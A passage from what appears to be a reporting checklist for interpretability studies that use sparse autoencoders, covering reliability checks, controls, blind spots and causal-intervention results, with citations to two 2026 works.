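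- **Sparse codes:** the type and size of the SAE, the number of active latents, the variance explained, and how much the distances change with another random start.
- **Reliability:** results for reworded texts and at least one other reasonable reading. *Geometric Reliability of Neural Population Codes* (2026) warns that the overall correlation between two halves of the data can hide instability in particular pairs, so the variation of individual distances matters too.
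- **Controls:** one case where the method should find an effect and one where it should not.
- **Blind spots:** examples of inputs or hypotheses that the chosen reading cannot tell apart.
- **Causal claims:** the results of interventions that played no part in the fitting. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) suggests reporting what fraction of the model's performance disappears without the component in question, and whether that component alone is enough to preserve the behavior.
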